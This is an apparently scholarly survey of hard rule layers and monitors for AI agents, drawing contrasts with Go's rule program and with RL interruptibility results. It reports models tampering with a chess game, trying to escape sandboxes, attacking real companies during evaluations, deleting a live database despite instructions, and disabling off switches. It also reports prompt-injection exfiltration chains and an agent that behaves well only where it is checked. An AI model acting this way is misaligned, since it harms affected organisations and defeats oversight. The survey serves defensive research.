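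Ray extends Schneider's result to agents that use tools, where a filter has to decide before each action takes effect and can't undo it. The filter must block every violation and leave every compliant run unchanged. Ray proves that it can do both only for safety properties, and only if it can recognise a violation from the history of actions and the facts available to it. A program can add up the day's transfers exactly, but a rule against emailing personal data to strangers requires a judgement about what counts as personal data. Ray assumes that this judgement is correct, but in practice it may come from a classifier that makes mistakes.

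### Monitors that insert or replace actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can do more than stop a program. An edit automaton can also suppress one of the program's actions while letting it continue, or insert actions of its own. This lets it enforce some rules that aren't safety properties.

The rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation isn't a safety property, because a missing confirmation could still come later. Ray explains how an edit automaton enforces it anyway. The automaton holds back each payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then releases both, so an unconfirmed payment never goes out.

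This works only if the payment can wait. A filter that has to decide immediately can't undo a payment it has allowed if the agent never confirms, and blocking the payment interferes with an agent that would have confirmed. Holding an action back also fails when the agent needs its result to continue, for example if the confirmation has to quote the payment's receipt number. Ray proves that letting such a filter replace actions, as some shields do, doesn't let it enforce any additional rules, although a good replacement may disrupt the agent less than a block.

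Inserting actions can still be useful. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a monitor that inserts a request for the user's consent before a risky operation, even if the agent tries to approve the operation itself. (MCP is a standard way of connecting AI models to tools.) A monitor could also satisfy the rule about answering customers by sending each one an automatic acknowledgement. But if customers need their problems solved, something has to work out the solutions, which was the agent's job.

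### Rules that compare several runs

Some rules are about how runs relate to each other, so no single run can show that an agent has broken them. Suppose an agent has access to a salary file and must not reveal anything about it. The agent invites a colleague to lunch on Tuesday if the boss earns more than £100,000, and on Wednesday otherwise. Either invitation is harmless by itself, and an agent that had never opened the file could have sent it. The invitation leaks information because a salary on the other side of £100,000 would have changed the day.

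Clarkson and Schneider named such rules in *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a *hyperproperty* is a set of acceptable systems, each described by all the runs it could produce. A ban on leaks is a hyperproperty. So is a requirement that the average response time over all runs stay below one second, since a slow run can be acceptable if the other runs are fast enough. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) gives robustness as another requirement that needs a comparison between runs.

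Removing options from a program can never break a safety property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the program satisfies the rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Restricting the program to outputting the secret breaks this rule, although the program does nothing it couldn't do before.

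People can look for such leaks by analysing a program's code, or by running an agent several times with different secrets and comparing the results. A monitor that sees only one run has to enforce a stricter safety property. The ban on sending messages after reading a file would stop the leak through lunch invitations, but it would also stop every harmless invitation once the agent had read any file.

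*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) offers a narrower rule. Its monitor, FORGE, records which messages, files and tool results may have influenced each action. One of its rules blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, but allows the same email call if it depends only on a public document. The rule is a safety property of the recorded history, so a monitor can enforce it. It still blocks some harmless emails, because a file that *may* have influenced an email did not necessarily do so. It also misses any influence that the record leaves out.

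### The same actions with different aims

Let h be everything the filter has observed so far, and let a be the action the agent proposes. The filter is a function F(h, a) that returns "allow" or "block". Suppose one agent wants to help its users and another wants to exploit them. If both propose the same a after the same h, F returns the same result for both, because their aims are not among its inputs. If the agents also act alike at every later step, the filter will treat them alike for the whole run.

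This is also why the proof that AlphaGo's moves are legal holds for all weights. The rule program takes only the game record and the move as inputs. Palumbo and colleagues rely on the same independence. If an agent reads a document containing hidden malicious instructions and then tries to send an email, their monitor works without any account of why the agent chose to send it.

A filter would need an input that depends on the two agents' aims to treat them differently, such as an agent's explanation of its action or a reading of its network's internal activity. But then the filter's decision would depend on the learned parts, and an agent trained to give reassuring explanations might get actions approved that should have been blocked. Such evidence can still be useful if it can only make the filter block more actions. Schneider notes that monitors working side by side enforce all their rules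 at once, because any of them can stop the program. A detector of bad intentions could therefore run alongside a hard rule layer without weakening it, though nobody could guarantee that it would catch every bad intention.

The argument applies only where the agents' actions and circumstances are the same. Agents with different aims will usually act differently at some point, and a filter can block the harmful action if its rules cover it. If two agents acted the same way in every possible situation, their different aims would affect no one. The difficult case is an agent that behaves like a helpful one until it finds a permitted action that serves its own aims at the users' expense.

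### A permitted email that helps or deceives

Suppose a shop lets an agent email customers about products they have asked about. The rule layer checks that the recipient has asked, that the message has no attachment and that the agent hasn't already written to that person today. A customer asks about a cheap washing machine. The shop has sold two thousand of them, and the agent truthfully replies, "Three buyers returned this model last month." A helpful agent might send this as a warning, but an agent trying to sell a more expensive machine might send the same words, hoping the customer won't ask how many were sold.

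The words, the recipient and the sales figures are the same in both cases, so any filter on actions and circumstances must allow both messages or block both. The shop could add a rule that any message about returns must also give the number of machines sold. That would make the message less misleading without anyone having to determine the agent's motive. But the agent could pick another true but misleading fact, and the shop would have to anticipate each one. A lie about the number of returns would be easier to stop, because the filter could compare the message with the shop's records.

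Bhattarai and Vu (2026) accept this limit for their own design in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. A rule-based gate outside the language model controls which of the model's proposed actions can run, and they prove that no text the model produces can make the gate run an action its rules deny. But they point out that a user with permission to send emails can still send harmful ones. The guarantee of Palumbo and colleagues also doesn't cover harm that the policy permits.

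A filter can do better if it has more context for an action. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls. Both calls in a pair had the same action and the same instruction wording, but one instruction came from the user and the other from the output of an untrusted tool. A judge given only the action could do no better than chance (50%). Given the context as well, a language model with 7 billion parameters assigned the unauthorised call the higher risk score in 96.7% of pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion in 50%.

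These calls differed in the source of the instruction, which ordinary software can record, as FORGE does. Software cannot record the agent's aims in the same way. In the washing machine example, the customer made the same request both times, so knowing its source would not help tell the cases apart.

Using a learned judge to fill the gaps can also reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In a separate test, Ray had the 3-billion-parameter model allow or block an agent's actions. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the judge blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. These are small models, and stronger ones would probably block fewer harmless actions.

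### The objection from undecidability

By Rice's theorem (1953), if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI and concludes that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary model is aligned. One might object that hard rules for agents must fail for the same reason.

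The proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on the *halting problem*. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program M, we can build another that first runs M and then, if M stops, does something forbidden. The new program is safe exactly if M never stops. A perfect safety checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

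Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not proved when Pérez-Acle wrote. No exception exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would look safe in any test of practical length.

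But most rule layers don't have to solve problems of this kind. AlphaGo's rule program checks one proposed move at a time, which always takes a finite number of steps, and never has to predict what the network will do. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a database query language in which every question about a finite set of facts gets an answer. Melo and colleagues also argue that people can still build provably aligned systems from parts already proved to be aligned. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but designers can still restrict a system to programs they can check.

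Undecidability can still be a problem for people writing the rules, who may want to check whether a set of rules can ever block anything. A rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can always determine this if the rules use two counters that can go up and down. A program can determine it for simpler rules whose counters only go up, such as daily spending limits.

### What it costs to refuse unverified code

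The objection is stronger when an agent can write and run code. A single action can then be a whole program, and a rule such as "never delete a customer's file" applies to everything the program might do. A filter can keep its guarantee by refusing any program it can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle points out that the verifier for *eBPF*, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, works this way.

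The drawback is that the filter also refuses harmless programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of approval rules, meaning one that never approves a harmful program, must leave out infinitely many harmless ones. For any such rules, one example is a program that searches for a proof, under those rules, that it is harmless, and opens the safe if it finds one. Sound rules can't approve this program, because it would then find the proof and open the safe. The program is therefore harmless, since it never finds a proof, but the filter still refuses it.

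Few people need to run that program, but refusals also affect ordinary work. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete duplicate photos from a folder, and the agent writes a script that compares the photos and deletes every extra copy. The script is correct, but the filter refuses it because the files it will delete depend on what is in the folder and can't be determined from the code alone. The agent then has to find a form of the program that the filter can check. For example, it could run a harmless script that lists the duplicates, then submit another that deletes those files by name.

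Other refusals are harder to work around. If the script uses a software library that the filter can't analyse, the agent has to do without the library or rewrite the part it needs. If the script repeats a calculation until the answer is accurate enough, the filter may be unable to prove that it will ever finish. A limit of a thousand repetitions solves that problem, but some calculations will then stop before the answer is accurate enough.

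How much a filter rejects depends on how well it can analyse programs. Pérez-Acle tested a crude check on tiny models of programs, accepting only those that contained no forbidden operation anywhere. It accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A computer can work through every state in models this small, so better analysis would have accepted all the safe ones.

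The alternative is to run the program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which a monitor checks each operation as it happens. When the photo script tries to delete a file, the monitor can check whether that file is a duplicate, without having to predict anything from the code. But it can only stop the script after it has started, perhaps when half the folder has already been reordered. A script that needs the internet also won't work if the sandbox has no connection.

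A time limit makes the problem decidable, since the filter can run the program in isolation until the time is up. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. Any checker that finishes well before the time limit will be wrong about that program.

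Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, and among those whose behaviour could be determined, about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each for 128 steps was enough to expose every unsafe one. But an agent doesn't choose its programs at random, and one with bad aims could write a program that waits until step 129 to do something unsafe. A filter that blocks whatever it can't prove safe would stop that program too, so the agent would gain nothing by making its code hard to analyse. However, the filter would also stop a well-meaning agent from using some harmless programs.

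## Why is a rule in the world weaker than a rule of Go?

AlphaGo can't play an illegal move because it can only choose from moves that its rule program creates. A rule for an agent on a computer usually forbids something the agent could otherwise do, so a separate mechanism has to stop it. That mechanism needs information and control that are already built into Go.

### Rules that create an activity

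Philosophers distinguish rules that create an activity from rules that regulate one that would exist anyway. John Rawls drew a version of this distinction in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), using baseball as an example. Without the rules of baseball, people could still throw a ball, run or swing a piece of wood, but they couldn't steal a base. John Searle called the two kinds *constitutive* and *regulative* rules in *Speech Acts* (1969). Chess would not exist without its constitutive rules, while table manners regulate eating, which people would do anyway.

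As Placani explains, Searle's usual form for a constitutive rule is "X counts as Y in context C", while a regulative rule has the form "Do X" or "If C, do X". Putting a stone on an empty point counts as a move in Go if certain conditions hold. "Do not email customer records to outsiders" is a regulative rule, and email works the same way whether or not a company adopts that rule.

People normally forbid only what someone might do. Schauer (2018), in *The Occasions of Law*, recalls signs on the Massachusetts Turnpike that told drivers not to reverse along the motorway if they missed their exit. The signs were there because cars can reverse on a motorway, and some drivers evidently did. Software can also allow what a rule forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) discusses tests of customer-service agents in which some tools carry out any well-formed request. If an agent cancels a booking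 that the company's policy makes non-refundable, the cancellation goes through without an error, because the policy exists only in a document the model is instructed to follow.

People can break the rules of a game and go on playing it, so AlphaGo's guarantee does not come from the nature of games. García-Carpintero, in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*, mentions the baseball pitcher Gaylord Perry, who is in the Hall of Fame although he is widely believed to have thrown illegal pitches throughout his career. One set of chess rules lets an illegal move stand if both players have made ten more moves before anyone notices it. García-Carpintero therefore treats constitutive rules as norms that a player can break while still playing the game.

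On a wooden board, a player can put a stone on any point, even an illegal one. AlphaGo's guarantee needs both a definition of the legal moves and a program that blocks all other moves and is the only way to change the board. An agent's rule layer must likewise be the only way for the agent to change its surroundings.

### What Go supplies for free

Five features of Go make that control easy. The rule program has access to the whole state of the game, every possible action is on a fixed list, and the program can compute exactly what each action does. Moves reach the board through a single channel, and a move means the same thing whatever is happening outside the game. An office agent that can read and write files, send email and run programs has none of these features by default.

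A short record contains everything needed to decide whether a Go move is legal. In a company, the facts that decide whether an action is acceptable may be scattered. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies agents that break company policy while using tools their users are entitled to use. The deciding facts are in permission records, file metadata or earlier conversations, and the model never receives them. Suppose an agent sends a project file to someone who left the project yesterday. The request and the file may contain no sign that this is wrong.

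The paper's remedy, a checker called Sentinel, works rather like AlphaZero's rule program. It keeps a graph of the organisation's data and relationships, applies each proposed action to a copy of the graph, and tests the result against seven conditions. Sentinel can check only what is in the graph, so if staffing changed yesterday, somebody has to update the graph before the agent sends a file.

Go has a fixed list of 362 actions, but an agent that writes its own programs has no comparable list. Even a short list of tools may allow a huge number of actions, since "send an email" covers every message anyone could write.

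The consequences of an action are also less certain than in Go. If an office agent deletes an old spreadsheet, the deletion may only free some disk space, or it may break a payroll program that reads the spreadsheet once a month. The file system carries out the deletion correctly in both cases and has no record of what depends on the file.

An office agent also starts with several channels and can sometimes gain more. For example, if it writes a file that another program later runs, it may act through that program's permissions as well as its own.

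Finally, an email's meaning depends on its context, while a stone on the centre point is the same move whoever plays it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) draws on a theory of privacy in which neither the data nor the recipient alone determines whether a disclosure is appropriate. For example, sending a patient's test results to a doctor is fine if the doctor is treating the patient.

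Rules in ordinary words also leave room for argument about what they cover. In simulated tests run by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, its models sometimes got around an explicit ban by arguing that it didn't apply, for example because publishing software to a public registry isn't really "attacking" the registry. Such an argument can't get AlphaGo an extra move, because the rule program doesn't take arguments as input.

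### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

A game of Go is legal exactly when every move in it is legal. But rules for agents are often about a result, regardless of the steps that lead to it, so each step can pass its check even though the sequence breaks the rule.

In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. One document the agent reads, a note from a vendor, contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy the invoices themselves.

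| Step | What the agent does | Why a check on that step allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the invoices | The task requires it |
| 2 | Copies invoice rows into a file, report.csv | The agent may create files |
| 3 | Emails report.csv to the auditor | The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable |

After step 3, the auditor has the rows the user wanted to withhold. A ban on copying rows would prevent this, but the agent may need a working copy to calculate the totals. A ban on emailing files to the auditor would also stop the agent from sending the totals.

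Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that, like FORGE, records which sources each file may draw on. If an agent makes a file z′ from sources z₁ to zₖ, the monitor gives it the combined ancestry of all of them:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

So report.csv inherits a link to the raw invoices. But a file of totals is also made from the invoices, and a monitor that checked only a file's sources would block the totals the user asked for. The monitor therefore also records the operation that produced each file, and compares the whole derivation with the user's restriction.

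The researchers tested it on agents built from two small language models, with 120 runs each that included planted instructions meant to cause a violation. Without the monitor, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 of those runs. With the monitor blocking, the numbers fell to 6 and 7. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks.

Most of the monitor's success came from its record of earlier steps. In a separate check on 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the full monitor caught 69, but it caught only 16 without its accumulated record. When some events were missing from the record, it caught 51, and blocking every uncertain case cut the completion of harmless tasks to 77%. A monitor like this needs a record almost as complete as the state of a Go board, and a company can't provide one if its software doesn't log every operation.

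Asking a person to approve each step doesn't solve the problem either. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or reject agents' requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt accepted 55% of the forbidden requests. Those who also saw the exact command, the user's original instructions and a full log accepted 32.5%. Those who saw a display that joined the relevant events into one statement accepted 24%, but with only 20 people per group, the difference between the last two results could be chance.

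In other chains, the forbidden result is a total. If a rule lets each action disclose up to d items, n actions can disclose nd. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task in which the user had agreed to only limited disclosure overall. An agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, though every action was authorised on its own. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. With a guard that kept a running total, it never did, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

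Some rules can't be checked even with a complete record of one run. Pandey and colleagues constructed an example in which a scheduling assistant offers one free slot if a busy period is an ordinary meeting and a different one if it is a confidential interview, so the slot offered reveals which it is. Nine language models checked the assistant's steps one at a time, and eight never blocked any. When given both runs side by side, all but one flagged the leak every time. The researchers also examined the designs of six existing safeguards for agents and found none that compares runs.

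### When the game is part of the computer

Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told reasoning models (language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) to beat a chess engine. The models also had wider access to the computer, and sometimes they tampered with the game instead of playing it.

A perfect implementation of the rules of chess would not have prevented this, because those rules cover moves and tampering with the game isn't a move. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that Searle's distinction is really between ways of describing an act, and his point applies here. "Moving a knight" describes an act that exists only in chess, while "changing data on a computer" describes one that anyone with access can do. The actions available to the models were of the second kind, and only a few of them were chess moves.

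AlphaGo's training rewarded only winning and did nothing to discourage cheating. But even if one of its networks had learned that altering the score would bring a win, it would have had no output that could alter the score.

Anthropic has since measured how often its own models try to break out of a sandbox, using simulated programming tasks that they could not complete without testing or breaking its limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a definite attempt to cross the boundary in 70% of runs, Claude Mythos 5 in 59% and Claude Opus 5 in 15%. The newer Claude Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic warns that the results depend on details of the automated system that ran the tests, but the trend suggests that training can make such attempts much rarer. A rule layer is supposed to hold whatever the model's weights are, so it has to withstand even a model that tries as often as Sonnet 4.6 did.

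### Real companies in a simulated exercise

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, let the models reach the internet. Neither Anthropic nor the partner knew this, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

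The single-channel assumption failed. In a sealed network of fictional companies, a tester can permit almost any action, because an attack there harms nobody. Such wide permissions were tolerable only as long as the network had no way out. The misconfiguration made the same actions harmful without changing any rule about what a model could do. Telling the models that they had no internet access did not close the connection.

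One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it could reach it from the exercise network. In Go, any move the rule program offers is legal, but being able to reach a computer over a network is no evidence of permission to attack it. The instructions didn't specify which systems were off limits. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the exercise with added hints that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

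Failures of this kind can also stay hidden, whereas anyone looking at a Go board can see an illegal stone. The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after an initial search of about 141,000 test runs had missed it. Anthropic acknowledged in its first report that checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. That check is like proving that AlphaGo's moves reach the board only through the search, but a network can have many routes, and an engineer can open another at any time.

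In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. It later judged the models more harshly, saying that they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but in most re-runs it continued. The configuration error let the models reach real companies, and what they did there depended on what they had learned. That is a serious problem for any plan to limit an agent's actions without changing its aims, because the aims start to matter as soon as the limits fail.

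Correct configuration would not have been enough in two other cases that summer. OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so the channel was working as intended, but the permitted set was too wide.

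### Making a computer more like Go

Another of Schauer's examples suggests a reply. To stop divers from petting sharks, a government could ban it, teach children not to do it, or build underwater barriers. A barrier works even on a diver who ignores the law and the lessons. Engineers can build software barriers too, by giving an agent few channels and a short list of commands. For example, the gate that Bhattarai and Vu propose accepts only commands from a finite list.

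This reply is strongest for things that exist only as records in a program. A booking is whatever the airline's system counts as a booking, so the airline can have that system block the cancellation of a non-refundable one instead of relying on the agent to remember the policy. A bank can also make it impossible to overdraw an account, because no transfer happens until its ledger records one. These are constitutive rules outside a game, and they can be as hard as the rules of Go if one program controls all changes to the records.

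Many real failures come from not enforcing a rule outside the model where that is possible. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions not to change anything. The only safeguard was a request to the model, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement. Ordinary access control could have blocked the deletion whatever the model did. Baracaldo contrasts strict rules like the ban on changes with fuzzy ones, such as a rule against flattering users and agreeing with whatever they say. Researchers are still working out what that rule covers, and no existing method can guarantee that a model follows it.

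Software also can't enforce some strict rules, because they concern things that no program controls. An email system can block a message containing a confidential figure, but no software can stop a person who has read the figure from repeating it. A bank's ledger can block a payment that would overdraw the account, but it can block a payment for goods that never arrived only if someone records whether they were delivered. If the agent keeps that record, the check depends on the agent's honesty.

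Restricting the commands also limits what the agent can do. People give agents a whole computer because they can't list every task in advance. With a fixed set of commands, somebody has to foresee each kind of task, write a command for it and work out what it could do in combination with the others. An airline's booking desk may need a few dozen commands. A research assistant that has to write new programs every day would need a command for running code, which would make the list of possible actions open-ended again.

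## Will the agent learn to work around the rules?

A rule layer can affect what an agent learns as well as what it does. If the agent trains with the layer in place, each blocked action becomes part of its experience, and training may teach it to avoid being blocked. Whether this happens depends on how the training method calculates an action's value, and some methods produce agents that act as though the rule didn't exist.

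### A robot that learns to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut down the robot and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that maximizes its reward stays indoors and sorts. The person wanted to keep the robot dry, but has taught it to avoid the more important job. The robot would get even more reward if it could disable its shutdown button.

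Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it ends up acting as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They compared two standard learning methods, *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*. Both keep a score Q(s,a) for each action in each state. After an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, they move its score towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′,a′), using the best-scoring action a′ in the new state.
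- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′,a′), using the action a′ that the robot actually carries out next.

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If we ignore it, Q-learning assigns being outside a value of 1, because the best action there is to carry a box. Sarsa assigns it a value of 0.5, because half the time the next action is a shutdown. So the Q-learning robot goes out, and the Sarsa robot stays in.

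Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses the action the agent would have chosen instead of the one the interruption forced.

### Proposed and executed actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this to every case where the executed action can differ from the one the agent proposes. Its *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), to the usual parts of a reinforcement learning problem (states, actions, rewards, a discount and the probabilities of each next state). This function gives the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, it equals π(a | s), the probability that the policy assigns to a in state s.

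For a rule that permits only the actions in a set A^C(s), the function is

P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z(s, π) if a is in A^C(s), and 0 otherwise,

where Z(s, π) is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions. This is the same operation as AlphaZero's mask, with the legal moves as the permitted set.

Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who examines the agent's network, or tests the agent in simulation, before letting it act. It covers accidents too, such as a damaged motor that no longer carries out some commands.

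### Two ways around a rule

Langlois and Everitt define two incentives that training can create. With an *adversarial state incentive*, training favours policies that steer towards states where the rule restricts the agent less, for example by disabling an off switch. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, it favours policies whose proposals avoid triggering the rule.

Suppose a filter blocks emails containing customer records from going to outsiders. An agent with the first incentive might move its work to a computer the filter doesn't cover. An agent with the second might rewrite the records in a form the filter doesn't recognise.

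Go players routinely do the first of these. When the ko rule forbids a recapture, a player makes a threat elsewhere on the board. Once the opponent answers it, the recapture is legal because the position has changed. This is good play and harmless, because no position in Go turns the ko rule off. The second incentive is also harmless in Go, since the only way to avoid triggering the rule program is to propose a legal move. The incentives become dangerous if the agent can reach a state where the rule stops working, or if a proposal can pass the filter and still do what the filter was meant to prevent.

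### How the training objective matters

Langlois and Everitt worked out which incentives arise under four training objectives.

| Objective | Example of a method | Steers towards laxer states? | Shapes proposals to avoid the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
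| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

*Evolution strategies* try many variants of a policy and keep what produces the highest total reward. If getting around the rule raises that reward, they favour policies that do so.

Q-learning looks for scores that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[max Q(s′,a′)],

where R is the reward and E is the average over possible next states. P_A does not appear in this equation, so its solution is the same whatever the rule is. The agent ends up with the scores it would have had if there were no rule.

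The other two objectives replace the maximum with the score of a single next action. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy proposes, so P_A again does not appear. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that takes effect, so its scores account for future blocks. But it proposes the action with the highest score as if that action were certain to take effect, which is why it has only the first incentive.

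The proofs for Q-learning require the agent to carry out every action in every state over and over, so that it learns what reward each one brings. Hard rules break this condition. Orseau and Armstrong meet it by letting some interruptions fail. In one of their schedules, an interruption at step t can take effect with probability 1 − 1/log t, so about 7% would still fail at the millionth step.

An agent never learns the reward for an action that the rule layer always blocks. If the scores are in a table, the blocked action keeps its starting score, and Q-learning still counts that score when it values the state. If the starting score is high, the agent may keep returning to a state where it can only propose something the layer will block. A programmer can prevent this by taking the maximum over permitted actions only, but then the agent plans around the rule, as AlphaZero does, and the first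 incentive returns.

### Behaving well only in the simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the methods in a small environment where the agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. 10% of the time, it gets the option it didn't choose. In either setting, it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality.

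If the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets a reward of −3. The table shows what the agents learned, with the average reward that follows from these numbers.

| Method | Prefers | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, is stopped | −2.6 |
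| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, is stopped | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that preferred reality and always worked properly would average 1.8. Each method produced the same behaviour in all 100 of its training runs.

Evolution strategies produced an agent that behaves well only where the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that cooperates until it no longer needs to. The agent didn't have to understand the supervisor to learn this, because training kept the policies that earned more. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents may be preferable even though they earn the least, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the scoring obvious.

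The trick works because the supervisor checks a simulated action instead of the real one. A rule layer that checks every real action avoids this problem if it can detect the exploit. But if the check is a neural network, the agent may find proposals that the network misclassifies, as some agents have already learned to do.

### The off switch and the whisky

Two more tests used tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small environments for studying safety problems. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal, unless the agent first steps on a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves are then random.

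Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Virtual Sarsa's result is less certain because individual runs switched back and forth between strategies.

The whisky and the supervisor both change which action takes effect, and each learning method either accounts for such changes or doesn't. Designers can treat the two cases differently by choosing which actions to record during training. If they record the moves the agent proposed while drunk, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. It will also learn to account for a safety filter if they record the proposals that the filter changed.

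Many researchers record the agent's proposed actions. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains that *on-policy* methods, which learn only from the current policy's choices, must store the proposed action instead of the filtered one. The filter then becomes part of the environment the agent learns about.

### What this means for language models

Developers usually train language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to high rewards. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes these methods, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, although a simple change can sometimes fix that. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such a fix always exists. The most reassuring results are therefore about Q-learning, not policy-gradient methods. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs also assume a table with a separate score for every state and action, which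 no language model has.

If a language model trains on office tasks with a rule layer in place, I expect it to learn some workarounds. Suppose the layer blocks a file transfer, the model finds another route, and the task counts as a success. Training will make that route more likely next time, whether it is a legitimate alternative or exploits a gap in the rules.

Adding the rule layer after training keeps the agent from learning to work around it during training. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Discovering Agents* (2022) that a trained policy with fixed weights generally won't adapt when its actions start to have different effects, though retraining would produce a different policy. Language models are a partial exception, since they can read an error message and try something else within the same task.

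Kenton and colleagues also question the cause-and-effect diagrams that Langlois and Everitt use to identify incentives. Such diagrams can mislead if a part that looks fixed responds to other parts of the system. A filter could be such a part if its developers keep updating it in response to the agent's behaviour. The equations and experiments do not depend on the diagrams.

### Does training under a rule teach the rule?

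If an agent trained under a rule for long enough, it might learn to follow the rule without help. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show why a mask doesn't teach this. Suppose four actions have equal scores, and the agent takes the first and gets a reward of 1. A policy-gradient update changes the four scores in the proportions

0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25.

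If a mask removes the third action, the proportions become

0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33.

The zero means the update contains no information about the masked action. The network can't take that action, so it never learns that the action is forbidden.

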